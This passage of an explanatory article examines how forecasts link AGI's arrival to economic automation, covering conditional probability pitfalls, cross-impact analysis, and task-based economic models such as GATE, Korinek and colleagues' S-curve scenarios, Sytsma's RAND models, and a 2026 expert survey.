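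Specifying the order of the events also helps. If a market covers automation three years after AGI, that later automation couldn't have caused AGI. But as dynomight points out, a hidden factor could still have caused both. The most reliable method is to decide at random whether the condition happens, which nobody can do with AGI.

Economists might learn more about AGI's effect on automation from differences in access to it than from whether it exists. If a court blocked AGI in one country for reasons unrelated to how ready its firms were to automate, economists could compare that country with similar ones where AGI was on sale. The US government's removal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 was an event of this kind, but it lasted only 19 days, too short to affect how many insurers automate.

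### If automation brings AGI closer

Feedback from automation can greatly change the chance of AGI. Suppose the whole economy automates at 4% a year before AGI, and the chance of AGI arriving is 3% a year plus 0.2 percentage points for every 1% of work that firms have automated. AGI then has a 48% chance of arriving within ten years, compared with 26% without the feedback. If firms automated only half as fast because they were waiting for AGI, the chance would fall to 39%.

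Automation can give AI developers knowledge as well as money. Second Thoughts notes that firms keep much economically valuable knowledge as trade secrets, and that privacy and security concerns also limit what developers can use for training. An AI company might therefore be able to learn how insurers settle disputed claims only by working for some of them.

Automation could also delay AGI. If job losses turned voters against AI, a government might restrict research.

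People disagree about how strong these links are. Sarma and colleagues report that people who expect AI to improve gradually after it reaches human level generally expect progress and adoption to be closely linked, with companies deploying each improvement and its effects becoming visible before the next large advance. Those who expect very rapid improvement think progress could outpace adoption, because AI could speed up AI research inside a laboratory before customers had adopted much of it. In that case, the laboratory's progress would depend little on revenue from recent models, and automation statistics would be a poor guide to how close AGI was.

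### Scott Alexander's estimates

In *My AI Opinions*, published in June 2026, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He gives a 25% chance that the diffusion gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. According to a footnote, the AI dates assume no catastrophe, such as nuclear war, and no international pause on AI research, so they are conditional forecasts.

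One reader used these figures to estimate the chance that AI will do half of all knowledge work by 2030, multiplying the 25% chance of AGI by 2027 by the 25% chance of a gap under three years to get about 6%. This is too low even if the two are independent, because AGI could also arrive at the end of 2028 and AI could be doing half of all knowledge work less than two years later. If one spreads Alexander's probabilities evenly between the dates he gives, arrivals after 2027 with short gaps add about 1.3 percentage points. Arrivals before the end of 2027 with gaps slightly over three years add another 0.7, for a total of about 8%.

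A more serious problem is that Alexander doesn't say whether the gap depends on when AGI arrives. The table shows several possibilities that all fit a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance of a gap under three years.

| Chance of a gap under three years if AGI arrives by 2027 | The same chance if AGI arrives later | Chance of both AGI by 2027 and a gap under three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 0% |
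| 10% | 30% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 17% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 25% |

A reader who multiplies assumes the middle row. Alexander's estimates alone don't justify that choice, but some of his arguments suggest a higher figure. His main reason to expect early AGI is that AI might speed up its own development. This would also shorten what he calls the superhuman gap, the time between AGI and AI that is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that this gap will last less than a year and a 50% chance that it will last less than four. He also argues that once AI is superintelligent, its ability to manage its own adoption matters more than anything else. So if AGI arrived by 2027 because AI was improving itself, AI far better than AGI might be helping firms automate by 2029.

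Regulation could link the two dates by moving them in the same direction. Strict rules might delay both AGI and its use, while a government that let laboratories develop AGI quickly might also let insurers adopt it quickly.

But society would also be less prepared for an early AGI. In 2027 many insurers would not have connected their files to any AI, regulators would have little experience with it, and there might be too few chips to do half of the world's knowledge work. If AGI arrived in 2045, firms would have had almost twenty more years to adopt weaker models. AI might already do 45% of knowledge work by then, and could reach half very soon after.

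Both arguments could be right. An early AGI might make both very short and very long gaps more likely, the short ones because AI was improving so fast and the long ones because society was unprepared. For 2030, the lack of preparation seems at least as important as the speed of AI progress, since even a superintelligent AI would have only three years to get past directors, regulators and chip shortages. A range of about 3% to 15% would be easier to defend than exactly 1/16.

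Adding medians is risky too. Alexander's median date for AGI is 2034 and his median gap is ten years, which suggests that AI will do half of knowledge work by 2044. But if the date and the gap are independent, and the probabilities are again spread evenly, the chance of this happening by 2044 with a gap of ten years or less is only about 32%. Cases where AGI arrives early and the gap is longer would raise the total chance, but Alexander gives no figures for gaps beyond ten years.

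His most likely scenario is much faster, with AGI arriving in 2031 and automating more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s. This is consistent with his medians, because the most likely date usually comes before the median when a forecast allows for very long delays.

Elsewhere in the essay, Alexander does not multiply two probabilities for this kind of reason. He puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 20% and the chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause at about 40%. If a pause removed the risk, multiplying 20% by the 60% chance of no pause would reduce it to 12%. He keeps it at about 20%, partly because pauses are more likely in futures that were already safer, such as those where AI develops slowly. He also thinks a pause would mostly delay the danger.

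### Cross-impact analysis

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis, a formal method for forecasting linked events, in 1966. They first used it in *Future*, a game that Kaiser Aluminum gave away as a promotion. Each card described a possible event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the probabilities of other events. Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, turned the method into a computer program in 1968 (Gordon, 1994, *Cross-Impact Method*).

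Experts first estimate the probability of each event. Then, for every pair, they estimate how probable one event would become if the other happened. Their estimates fill a matrix like this invented one for 2035.

| If this happens | Initial probability | AGI becomes | Law becomes | Automation becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI exists | 40% | – | 30% | 50% |
| A law requires a person to approve claims decisions | 20% | 40% | – | 10% |
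| Machines settle most claims alone | 30% | 50% | 30% | – |

The program works with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Automation starts at a probability of 30%, which is odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. AGI would raise that probability to 50%, which is odds of 1, so AGI multiplies the odds of automation by 2.33. The law would multiply the odds by 0.26. Multiplying odds keeps every probability between 0% and 100%, however many events push in the same direction.

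To simulate one future, the program picks an event at random, say AGI, and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.4, AGI happens, and the probability of automation rises to 50% and that of the law to 30%. If the program picks the law next and it also happens, the odds of automation fall from 1 to 0.26, a probability of 21%. The program then draws a number for automation, and if it is above 0.21, this future has AGI and the law but no automation. When an event doesn't happen, the program uses a different set of multipliers, calculated from the same matrix. The program repeats this process many times and counts how often each event occurs.

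The forecaster can then set one event's probability to 100% and see how the other probabilities change. In an example about the chemical industry, Gordon did this for increased government intervention in innovation. In the experts' matrix, this event raised the chance of declining returns on conventional research from 20% to 40%, but in the simulation the chance rose to only 29%.

The random order of events probably explains the difference. About half the time, the program gets to government intervention after it has already determined whether returns decline, so the intervention comes too late to affect that outcome. The average of 20% and 40% is 30%, very close to the result, and Gordon's other test results are also about halfway between the initial and conditional probabilities. Random ordering would be a serious flaw in a forecast of AGI and automation, because the forecaster wants to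 know which comes first. Later versions of the method track events over time instead.

### Judgements that contradict each other

Experts often cannot tell whether their answers in a matrix are consistent. Gordon gives a simple check. If one event has a 50% chance and another has a 60% chance, both must happen in at least 10% of futures, and they can both happen in at most 50%. The probability of the first event, given the second, must therefore lie between 10/60 and 50/60, or 17% and 83%. For two events $A$ and $C$, the limits are

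$$\frac{P(A) + P(C) - 1}{P(C)} \le P(A \mid C) \le \frac{P(A)}{P(C)}$$

with 0 and 1 as the outer limits. This catches few mistakes when both events are unlikely. For Alexander's two 25% estimates, the limits are 0 and 100%, as in the first and last rows of the table of his estimates.

The invented matrix passes this check but is still inconsistent. In it, the law lowers the chance of automation from 30% to 10%, while automation raises the chance of the law from 20% to 30%. These cannot both be conditional probabilities, because the first implies that the law and automation both happen in 20% × 10%, or 2%, of futures, and the second implies 30% × 30%, or 9%. If learning that the law has passed makes automation less likely, then learning that automation has happened must also make the law less likely. Both effects are reasonable as claims about causes, since a law could stop insurers from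 automating, and widespread automation could provoke a law.

Gordon's chemical example has the same fault. More use of plastics makes government intervention more likely, while intervention makes the use of plastics less likely. The chance of both is 4.5% by one calculation and 2% by the other. The experts seem to be describing causes, while the method treats their answers as conditional probabilities. Asking about dates would help, because a law in 2028 can reduce automation in 2032, and automation in 2028 can lead to a law in 2032, without contradiction.

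The number of conditional judgements also grows quickly, from 90 for ten events to 1,560 for 40, and Gordon warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". The matrix covers only pairs of events, so it cannot record a judgement that AGI might speed up automation a great deal under loose rules but hardly at all under strict ones. Gordon also admits that nobody has proved the method's basic assumption, that people estimate conditional probabilities more accurately than simple ones. He does think finding a contradiction is useful, because it makes the experts reconsider their beliefs.

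### Other ways to combine judgements

Cross-impact balances use scores instead of probabilities. Analysts list the main factors and the states each could be in, then score how strongly each state promotes or hinders the others. According to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, the aim is to identify possible stable futures.

Suppose AGI exists and adds 2 to the score for fast adoption and 1 to the score for strict rules. Strict rules subtract 3 from the score for fast adoption, and fast adoption adds 2 to the score for strict rules because it alarms voters. Loose rules and slow adoption have no effect. Fast adoption under loose rules is unstable because strict rules would score +3, so the rules would tighten. Fast adoption would then score −1, so adoption would slow. Strict rules would still score +1 because of AGI, so they would stay in place. Slow adoption under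 strict rules is therefore the only stable future.

In ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, the developers recommend the method for systems that people understand only qualitatively and that are too complex to analyse in their heads. It can rule out internally inconsistent scenarios, but it doesn't estimate how likely the remaining ones are or when they would happen.

A Bayesian network keeps the probabilities and ensures that they are consistent with each other, though they can still all be wrong. The forecaster draws an arrow from each cause to its effects, then gives the probability of each event for every combination of its direct causes. The example of fast and slow progress has one arrow from progress to AGI and another from progress to automation, so it needs only five probabilities. An event with ten direct causes, however, needs 1,024. The arrows also cannot form a loop,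 so the forecaster has to treat each year separately to include feedback, with automation in 2028 affecting capability in 2029.

Simulations can handle feedback and delays more easily. In each run, a computer steps through the years, randomly determines whether AGI arrives in each one, and changes the rate of automation if it does. A forecaster can let that rate depend on the rules in force, the supply of chips or how much firms have already automated. But the forecaster must choose a number for each of these effects, and there is little data on AGI to base it on. Sarma and colleagues conclude that no model of how technical capability leads to the transformation of society has validated parameters.

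Three numbers are enough for a forecast about only AGI and automation: the chance of AGI, the chance of automation if AGI arrives, and the chance of automation if it doesn't. Any three percentages are consistent with each other. In the example of fast and slow progress, they are 31%, 49% and 14%, which together imply a 25% chance of automation overall. A forecaster who wants to claim that AGI would cause the automation can add a fourth number, the chance of automation if somebody prevented AGI and changed nothing else.

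## Economic models that connect capability to automation

Economists usually model automation by dividing all work into tasks. In these task-based models, firms give each task to people or machines, whichever costs less. The modeller decides which tasks AI can do and how many of those tasks firms give to it. Some models use an equation in which deployment follows capability after a delay. In others, firms use AI as soon as it is cheap enough, or the modeller sets capability and deployment separately.

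### Models that run on computing power

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how AI could take off measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the number of calculations behind an AI system with the quality of its algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the calculations, effective compute doubles. Davidson asks how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them.

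The answer depends heavily on what Davidson calls the FLOP gap (a FLOP is a single calculation by a computer). This gap measures, in factors of ten, how much more effective compute AI needs to do everything than to start affecting the economy significantly. A gap of four means 10,000 times as much.

Davidson's path describes what AI could do. It counts a task once firms could profitably hand it to AI with less than about a year of engineering and workflow changes. It leaves out longer delays, such as a firm waiting five years for its directors or regulator to agree. Using the path to forecast actual automation therefore assumes that hardly any firms have such delays.

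*GATE* (2025), by Epoch AI, puts Davidson's gap inside a model of the world economy. The share of tasks that AI can do is

$$f = f_0 + (1 - f_0)\,\frac{\log_{10}(C / C_0)}{G}$$

where $C$ is the effective compute behind the most capable system, $C_0$ is the amount at which the share starts to rise, $f_0$ is the share before then, and $G$ is the FLOP gap. Suppose $f_0$ is 10% and effective compute grows tenfold a year. With a gap of four, AI gains 22.5 percentage points a year and goes from 20% to 100% in about three and a half years. With a gap of two, it takes less than two.

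AI also needs computing every time it does a task. *GATE* models an economy in which a planner acts for the benefit of consumers and divides effective compute between training better models and running existing ones. The planner automates a task when the benefit exceeds the running cost, so AI may be able to do a task some time before anyone uses it for that. In one of the paper's examples, using 100 times as much computing each time a model runs lets it do tasks that would otherwise require ten times as much training. An insurer might find that such a model could settle disputed claims but would cost more than a human adjuster.

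The planner also cannot build quickly without paying extra. Adding $I$ of new machinery in a year to an existing stock of $K$ costs

$$I + \frac{a I^2}{2K}$$

If $K$ is 100 and $a$ is 2, adding 10 costs 11, but adding 50 costs 75. For chips the cost rises more steeply, because a new factory takes about two years to build. Chips also wear out or become obsolete at about 30% a year. These costs delay automation by keeping computing scarce. They don't include the time an insurer would need to change how it works, so in the model an insurer with enough chips uses them at once.

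Automation also speeds up AI progress in GATE, because higher output pays for more chips and research. The model's planner normally knows exactly how AI will improve and can invest years ahead. In an optional version, the planner suspects that AI may stall before it can do everything, and tends to invest more cautiously until progress rules that out. This caution also delays better AI.

In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Benjamin Golub praises GATE for distinguishing better chips, which improve only new equipment, from better software, which improves every chip already installed. Golub mainly criticizes GATE for using a single fixed number to represent how well human and AI work combine. AI might at first make experienced staff more valuable by doing routine work for them, and later supervise or replace them. Golub also recommends studying taxes, subsidies and other reasons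 why companies might invest differently than a planner would. Companies may do too little research because others share the benefits, or too much because others bear the risks.

Golub also asks how the cost of running a model depends on its size. GATE assumes that a larger model can need less computing for a given task, although larger models usually cost more per token. The relationship between size and cost matters a great deal for deployment in GATE, where only running costs and the supply of chips keep AI from doing everything it is capable of. Even if GATE had this relationship right, it would still leave out the months that a firm spends on access rights, checks and liability.

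### How the difficulty of tasks sets the pace

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide work into small tasks and rank them by complexity. Their preferred measure of complexity is the amount of computing a machine needs to do the task. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises at a constant exponential rate. The pace of automation depends on how many tasks lie at each level, so it can vary even when computing advances steadily.

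Suppose the computing frontier doubles every year. If each doubling automates 5% of the remaining tasks, people still do about 60% of their current tasks after ten years, and machines never take over all of them. But if the hardest human task needs only 1,000 times as much computing as today's frontier, machines can do every task in ten years. GATE's formula is the special case in which each tenfold increase in computing automates the same number of tasks.

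Korinek and Suh simulate four cases. In "business as usual", machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and wages and output keep rising at about their historical pace. In two others, AGI arrives after 20 years or after five, a range based on a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Growth becomes about ten times as fast, and wages collapse as machines come close to doing every task. In the fourth case, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate. Wages fall after the burst but recover once the economy has built enough capital to make labour scarce again.

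In this model, firms use a machine as soon as it can do a task and costs less than a worker, with no time needed to prepare. AGI is defined as AI that can do every task people can, so full automation becomes possible the day AGI arrives.

Korinek and Suh suggest that a task "too complex" to automate could also be one that society chooses to keep for people, such as judging a court case. This is convenient, but it combines a legal barrier with a technical one. More computing power can make a hard task possible to automate, but judging would stay reserved for people until the law or public opinion changed. In an extension of the model, they treat jobs reserved for people separately and find that enough of them could keep wages rising even after machines could do every task.

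### Counting AI workers

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, counts AI workers instead of tasks. This RAND report compares a "Tool World", where AI only makes people more productive, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace them and copy itself. In Agent World, the number of AI workers is

$$L_{AI} = \chi K_c$$

where $K_c$ is the stock of computing hardware and $\chi$ is the number of full-time AI workers that each unit of hardware can run. Each AI worker does as much as one to ten people. After a takeoff year, which the simulation draws at random from 2026 to 2030, $\chi$ rises as computing gets cheaper. In the fastest version, halving the price of computing doubles the number of AI workers per unit of hardware.

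On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, and its economy is three to four times as large by 2045. The median difference is 2.6 points, because a few simulations with explosive growth raise the average. In about 2% of simulations, Tool World grows faster because the AI workers are inefficient and short of computing power. The results depend most on $\chi$ and on how much society invests in computing, which ranges from 0.3% to 10% of GDP.

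Sytsma assumes a frictionless transition and presents the Agent World results as an upper bound. In the model, an AI worker starts as soon as the hardware exists, without the 12-month delay that the insurer in the earlier example faced even with AGI. Sytsma also estimates that bringing Agent World forward by one year would be worth about 60% of a year's GDP. That figure would be lower if firms needed several years to use the new workers, because the gains would come later and fewer of them would fall before 2045.

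### Separate curves for capability and diffusion

The Anthropic Institute model by Korinek and colleagues separates what AI can do from how much people use it. AI affects a share $m$ of all tasks in the economy, and people use it for a share $d$ of the instances of those tasks. AI therefore takes part in $m \times d$ of all task instances. Each share follows its own S-curve:

$$m_t = \frac{0.624}{1 + e^{-\kappa_m (t - t_m)}} \qquad d_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa_d (t - t_d)}}$$

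The limit for $m$ is 0.624 because 62.4% of American workers have cognitive jobs, meaning management, professional, sales and office work. The model leaves out robots. In mid-2026, $m$ is 0.14 and $d$ is 0.10. The researchers choose values of $m$ and $d$ for the start of 2030, which determine how steep the curves are.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected tasks ($m$) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
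| Diffusion ($d$) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Task instances that involve AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of these that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to these scenarios. Their three diffusion curves rise from 10% to 90% in about 19, 9 and 6 years. In some American states, hybrid corn spread at least as fast as the fastest curve. The middle curve is about as fast as the recent rise in the share of American firms using AI.

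In the extreme scenario, AI could do about 80% of cognitive tasks by 2030 and would take part in almost half of them. This is close to the negative diffusion gap described earlier, though Scott Alexander defines the start of the gap by counting jobs rather than tasks.

### A case the scenarios leave out

No equation in this model connects $m$ to $d$. The researchers chose to pair high capability with fast diffusion in the three scenarios, but the equations would work with any other pairing. The table shows how much of the economy's work would involve AI in 2030 for each combination.

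| | Slow diffusion (0.2) | Medium (0.4) | Fast (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability (0.2) | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| Medium capability (0.3) | 6% | 12% | 18% |
| High capability (0.5) | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The published scenarios are the 4%, 12% and 30% on the diagonal. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but spread as slowly as in the modest one, it would take part in 10% of task instances instead of 30%. This is less than the 12% in the top right corner, where AI is much weaker but spreads quickly.

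The effect on productivity shrinks in the same proportion. To a first approximation, AI raises total factor productivity, meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined, by

$$0.6 \times m \times d \times a$$

where 0.6 is labour's share of income and $a$ is the productivity gain on each instance, in natural logarithms. In the extreme scenario $a$ is 0.8, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14%. With slow diffusion it gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 5%. The model's exact formula gives about 13% and 4%. If displaced workers all found new jobs immediately, cognitive occupations would lose about 6% of their workers with slow diffusion and 23% with fast diffusion.

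Korinek and colleagues come closest to this case when they use the expectations of American adults they surveyed in August 2026. The median answers put $m$ at 0.44, near its value in the extreme scenario, but $d$ at only 0.40. When the researchers ran each respondent's answers through the model, the median GDP gain was 8.6%, about the same as in the substantial scenario. The paper's online tool also lets users set $m$ and $d$ separately.

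A user could add the missing link by making diffusion speed up when AI crosses some threshold. For example, $d$ could follow the slow curve before the crossing and the fast curve afterwards, making diffusion about three times as fast, while $m$ reaches 0.5 in 2030 regardless.

| When AI crosses the threshold | Diffusion in 2030 | Task instances that involve AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not before 2030 | 0.20 | 10% |
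| Start of 2029 | 0.29 | 15% |
| Start of 2028 | 0.41 | 21% |
| Mid-2026 | 0.60 | 30% |

A crossing at the start of 2029 triples the diffusion speed but adds only five percentage points by 2030. The published scenarios cannot show such an effect because each uses a single diffusion speed from mid-2026 onwards.

### Why a jump in capability is hard to represent

The easiest way to add AGI to this model would be to raise $m$ to its limit on the day AGI arrives. At the start of 2028 in the substantial scenario, $m$ is about 0.20 and $d$ about 0.19, so AI takes part in 4% of task instances. If AGI arrived then, and $m$ jumped to its limit of 0.624 while $d$ stayed the same, AI's share would immediately triple to 12%.

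But nobody would yet be using AI for the new tasks, so $d$, which is an average over all affected tasks, should drop to about 0.06 at the same moment, leaving AI's share at 4%. Keeping $d$ unchanged assumes that firms instantly use AI as much for the new tasks as for tasks it has been able to do for years. Under that assumption, an insurer that used AI for a fifth of its letters would immediately start using it for a fifth of its disputed claims.

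The starting value of $m$ also includes some adoption, because it comes from observed exposure, which depends on how people already use Claude. The values for 2030 are instead based on ratings of which tasks AI could feasibly do. Part of the rise in $m$ may therefore be people starting to use AI for tasks it could already do in 2026. The model's output would not show this, because it depends only on the product of $m$ and $d$.

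The economy has no effect on AI's capability in this model either. A richer economy spends more on research, but in the extreme scenario this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, and the new ideas do not improve AI. The researchers say the assumed values of $a$ already include, in effect, any gains from AI improving itself. In GATE, by contrast, automation can pay for better AI.

The extreme scenario also depends on how much capital investors supply. If they supply only a little more when returns rise, GDP rises by 21% instead of 32%, and the average wage falls 9% below its path without AI. If they supply as much capital as firms want at today's return, GDP rises by 43% and the average wage by 30%. A shortage of chips could therefore reduce the gains from AI even if $m$ and $d$ turned out as assumed.

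### Weak links

In most of these models, doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another. An insurer that could decide claims instantly would still have to wait for someone to inspect a flooded house. Economists call the slow task a weak link, and it limits how much faster the whole job gets.

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one task can replace another. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, and report that the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume an even lower value. Suppose AI lowers the cost of tasks that account for 10% of all spending to a fraction $c$ of what it was. If labour is the only other input and workers can move freely to the remaining tasks, a $\sigma$ of 0.5 means that output is multiplied by

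$$\frac{1}{(0.9 + 0.1\sqrt{c})^2}$$

| Cost of the tasks AI does | Rise in output |
|---|---|
| Half the original | 6% |
| A tenth | 15% |
| A hundredth | 21% |
| Nothing | 23% |

Output could never rise by more than 23%, however good AI became at these tasks. With a $\sigma$ of 0.25, the limit would be 15%. Output can grow much more only if AI takes over more tasks. If AI did half of all work at no cost, output would quadruple with a $\sigma$ of 0.5.

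Weak links would therefore reduce the effect of AGI on output if firms were slow to use it. When a laboratory first reached AGI, the tasks that firms had already automated might become cheaper, but the tasks people still did would cost as much as before. Output would accelerate only as firms automated the remaining tasks, including those with the most rules and checks.

Automation can be fast even when output grows slowly. When an insurer replaces an adjuster with AI that costs 5% less, the whole wage goes to the owners of machines, while the economy gains only the 5%. Korinek and colleagues show that this can happen on a large scale. They take the values for capability, diffusion and productivity from the substantial scenario and the automation share from the extreme scenario, and assume no new tasks for people, slow re-employment and a limited supply of capital. GDP rises by 7.2%, but total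 labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP.

The model also uses a $\sigma$ of 0.5 between instances of the same task, so a claim settled by AI is a poor substitute for one settled by an adjuster. This value seems too low, because most policyholders would probably accept either if the payment was right. An insurer that used AI could therefore cut its prices and take business from those that did not. Competition would then speed up diffusion, even if no existing insurer reorganised. The model can't capture this effect because the modeller chooses $d$ in advance.

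Sytsma's Agent World instead assumes that AI and human workers are perfect substitutes in production. Adding AI workers then raises output even if people don't work any faster. This assumption helps explain why Agent World can grow so much faster than most of the other scenarios, but it also makes the results a poor guide to an economy in which some tasks still need people.

### Models in which deployment follows capability

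*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026) includes an equation for the adoption delay. Song examines what AGI would do to profits if only human labour creates new value, an assumption from Marxist economics that most economists reject. Under that assumption, profits tend to zero as AI replaces the last workers. The adoption equation does not rely on the assumption and could be used in any of the other models.

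In Song's model, capability $A$ grows exponentially. As it rises, AI can do a larger share of tasks, $q$, and each task costs less. The share it actually does, $\alpha$, changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = \lambda\,(q - \alpha)\,G$$

where $\lambda$ is the speed of adoption. $G$ is close to 0 when AI costs much more than a worker, 0.5 when the costs are equal, and close to 1 when AI is much cheaper. Firms therefore close the gap between what AI could do and what it does, but only once this pays.

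| Time | Tasks AI could do | Cost of AI relative to a worker | Tasks AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.2 | 79% | 1.7 | 0.2% |
| 31.2 | 90% | 1.0 | 16% |
| 35.4 | 96% | 0.5 | 65% |
| 39.7 | 99% | 0.2 | 88% |
| 49.0 | More than 99.9% | Less than 0.01 | 99% |

In Song's model, AI becomes able to do 99% of tasks at time 39.7 and is doing 99% of them by 49.0, a lag of 9.3. Song does not say whether the units are years, and chose the numbers to illustrate the model rather than to fit data. When AI can do 79% of tasks, firms use it for almost none because it costs too much. Most adoption happens quickly once AI costs the same as human labor. Much of the early delay therefore comes from waiting for AI to become worth buying, as with the tractor.

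The lag mostly reflects the choice of $\lambda$, which is 0.28. If AGI appeared suddenly, could do every task, and cost almost nothing, firms would automate half of all tasks after 2.5 units of time, 90% after 8.2 and 99% after 16.4. Doubling $\lambda$ would halve these times. But $\lambda$ does not depend on how capable AI is, so AGI in the model cannot speed up adoption by integrating itself into firms. To allow for that, a modeller would have to make $\lambda$ rise with $A$, and would need evidence of how much.

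The RAND model in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) links capability and deployment in both directions. It follows two rival economies and separately tracks the leader's advantage in technology, deployment and hardware. Better technology leads to wider deployment. Developers learn from deployment how to improve the technology, and income from deployment pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, the rival catches up by copying and investing.

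An invented example shows why the strength of these links matters. Suppose the leader's deployment advantage settles at the same size as its technology advantage. Each year, copying removes 20% of the technology advantage, while lessons from deployment add back 15%. The advantage then shrinks by 5% a year, and the rival eventually catches up. If deployment added back 25%, the advantage would grow by 5% a year.

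Sytsma finds both outcomes across thousands of simulations. Even if AI never improves itself rapidly, deployment and reinvestment can be enough for a leader to pull away permanently. The rival can do the most to prevent this while the gap is small. But the model assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that firms can deploy it reliably. If a country's insurers and hospitals took ten years to change, it would learn and earn much less from an early research lead.

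### How each model treats the link

A forecaster who uses a result from any of these models also takes on its assumption about how capability leads to deployment.

| Model | What drives capability | What drives deployment | Link between them | Result that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Effective compute | Mostly outside the 20%-to-100% path | Less than about a year of integration, by definition | The path shows when AI could do the work, which may be long before it does |
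| *GATE* | Effective compute, which output helps pay for | Running costs and the supply of chips | Equations in both directions, with no delay for reorganising firms | How quickly growth accelerates |
| Korinek and Suh | A frontier that grows at a fixed rate | The cost of machines relative to wages | Firms use any machine that is cheaper | Wages collapse when AI can do everything |
| Sytsma, Agent World | A random takeoff year and cheaper computing | The stock of hardware | AI workers start at once | The economy is three to four times as large by 2045 |
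| Korinek and colleagues | An S-curve the researchers chose | A separate S-curve they chose | None in the equations, only in the pairing of scenarios | The 32% rise in GDP needs both high capability and fast diffusion |
| Song | Exponential growth | The gap between what AI could do and what it does, once AI is cheap | An equation with a fixed speed | The lag of 9.3 units of time |
| Sytsma, rival economies | Research and lessons from deployment | Better technology and more hardware | Feedback in both directions | Whether an early lead fades or grows |

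## Surveys, conditional forecasts and written scenarios

Researchers can ask experts about the link between capability and automation instead of writing an equation for it. They describe a level of AI capability and ask what the economy would look like if AI reached it. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put such questions to 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies, and the rest studied AI policy. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The survey took eight hours on average.

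### Three descriptions of AI in 2030

Respondents read three long descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| In general | "a capable assisting technology" | "an effective collaborator" | "competing with the best human minds and workers", and able to surpass them |
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in fields such as solar cells, with human assistants | Cuts years of research to days, weeks or months |
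| Freelance programming | Handles about half of one-day jobs | Handles almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
| Customer service | Resolves most complaints alongside a human team | Could replace nearly all of the team if customers accept it | No human does better |
| Household robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any American home as well as most people | Do it in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing too |

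Each respondent then estimated the chance that, at the end of 2030, a panel of experts would choose each description as the best match. On average, economists gave slow progress 39%, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13%, and the public gave it 18%.

AI has already gone beyond part of the slow description, in which AI systems in 2030 "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems". In 2026 AI solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics. But humanoid robots could still do little useful work in 2025, so a panel in 2030 might find that progress in different areas matches different descriptions.

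### Forecasts under rapid progress

Respondents forecast economic growth and the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was about 62% in early 2026. The table gives their median forecasts.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, 2045–49, overall forecast | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
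| Yearly growth, 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–49, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation in 2050, overall forecast | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation in 2050, if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

The paper's summary gives the combined medians for economists and AI experts under rapid progress, which are growth of around 4% and participation of 55%. That growth would be about as fast as in the postwar boom. No group's median was close to the 30% a year that some writers on advanced AI have discussed.

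There is a lot of uncertainty around the medians. If progress is rapid, the median economist's 80% range is 1% to 7% for growth in the late 2040s and 45.5% to 61% for participation in 2050.

The 55% figure also depends on how Karger and colleagues weighted the answers. They gave more weight to experienced and North American economists, who were less likely to take part in the survey, and the largest weight was 13 times the smallest. Without the weights, the economists' median for participation in 2050 under rapid progress is 58%.

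Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation under rapid progress, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. They estimate this by comparing the economists' forecasts for rapid and slow progress. They acknowledge that the difference between these two conditional forecasts may not equal the effect of AI itself.

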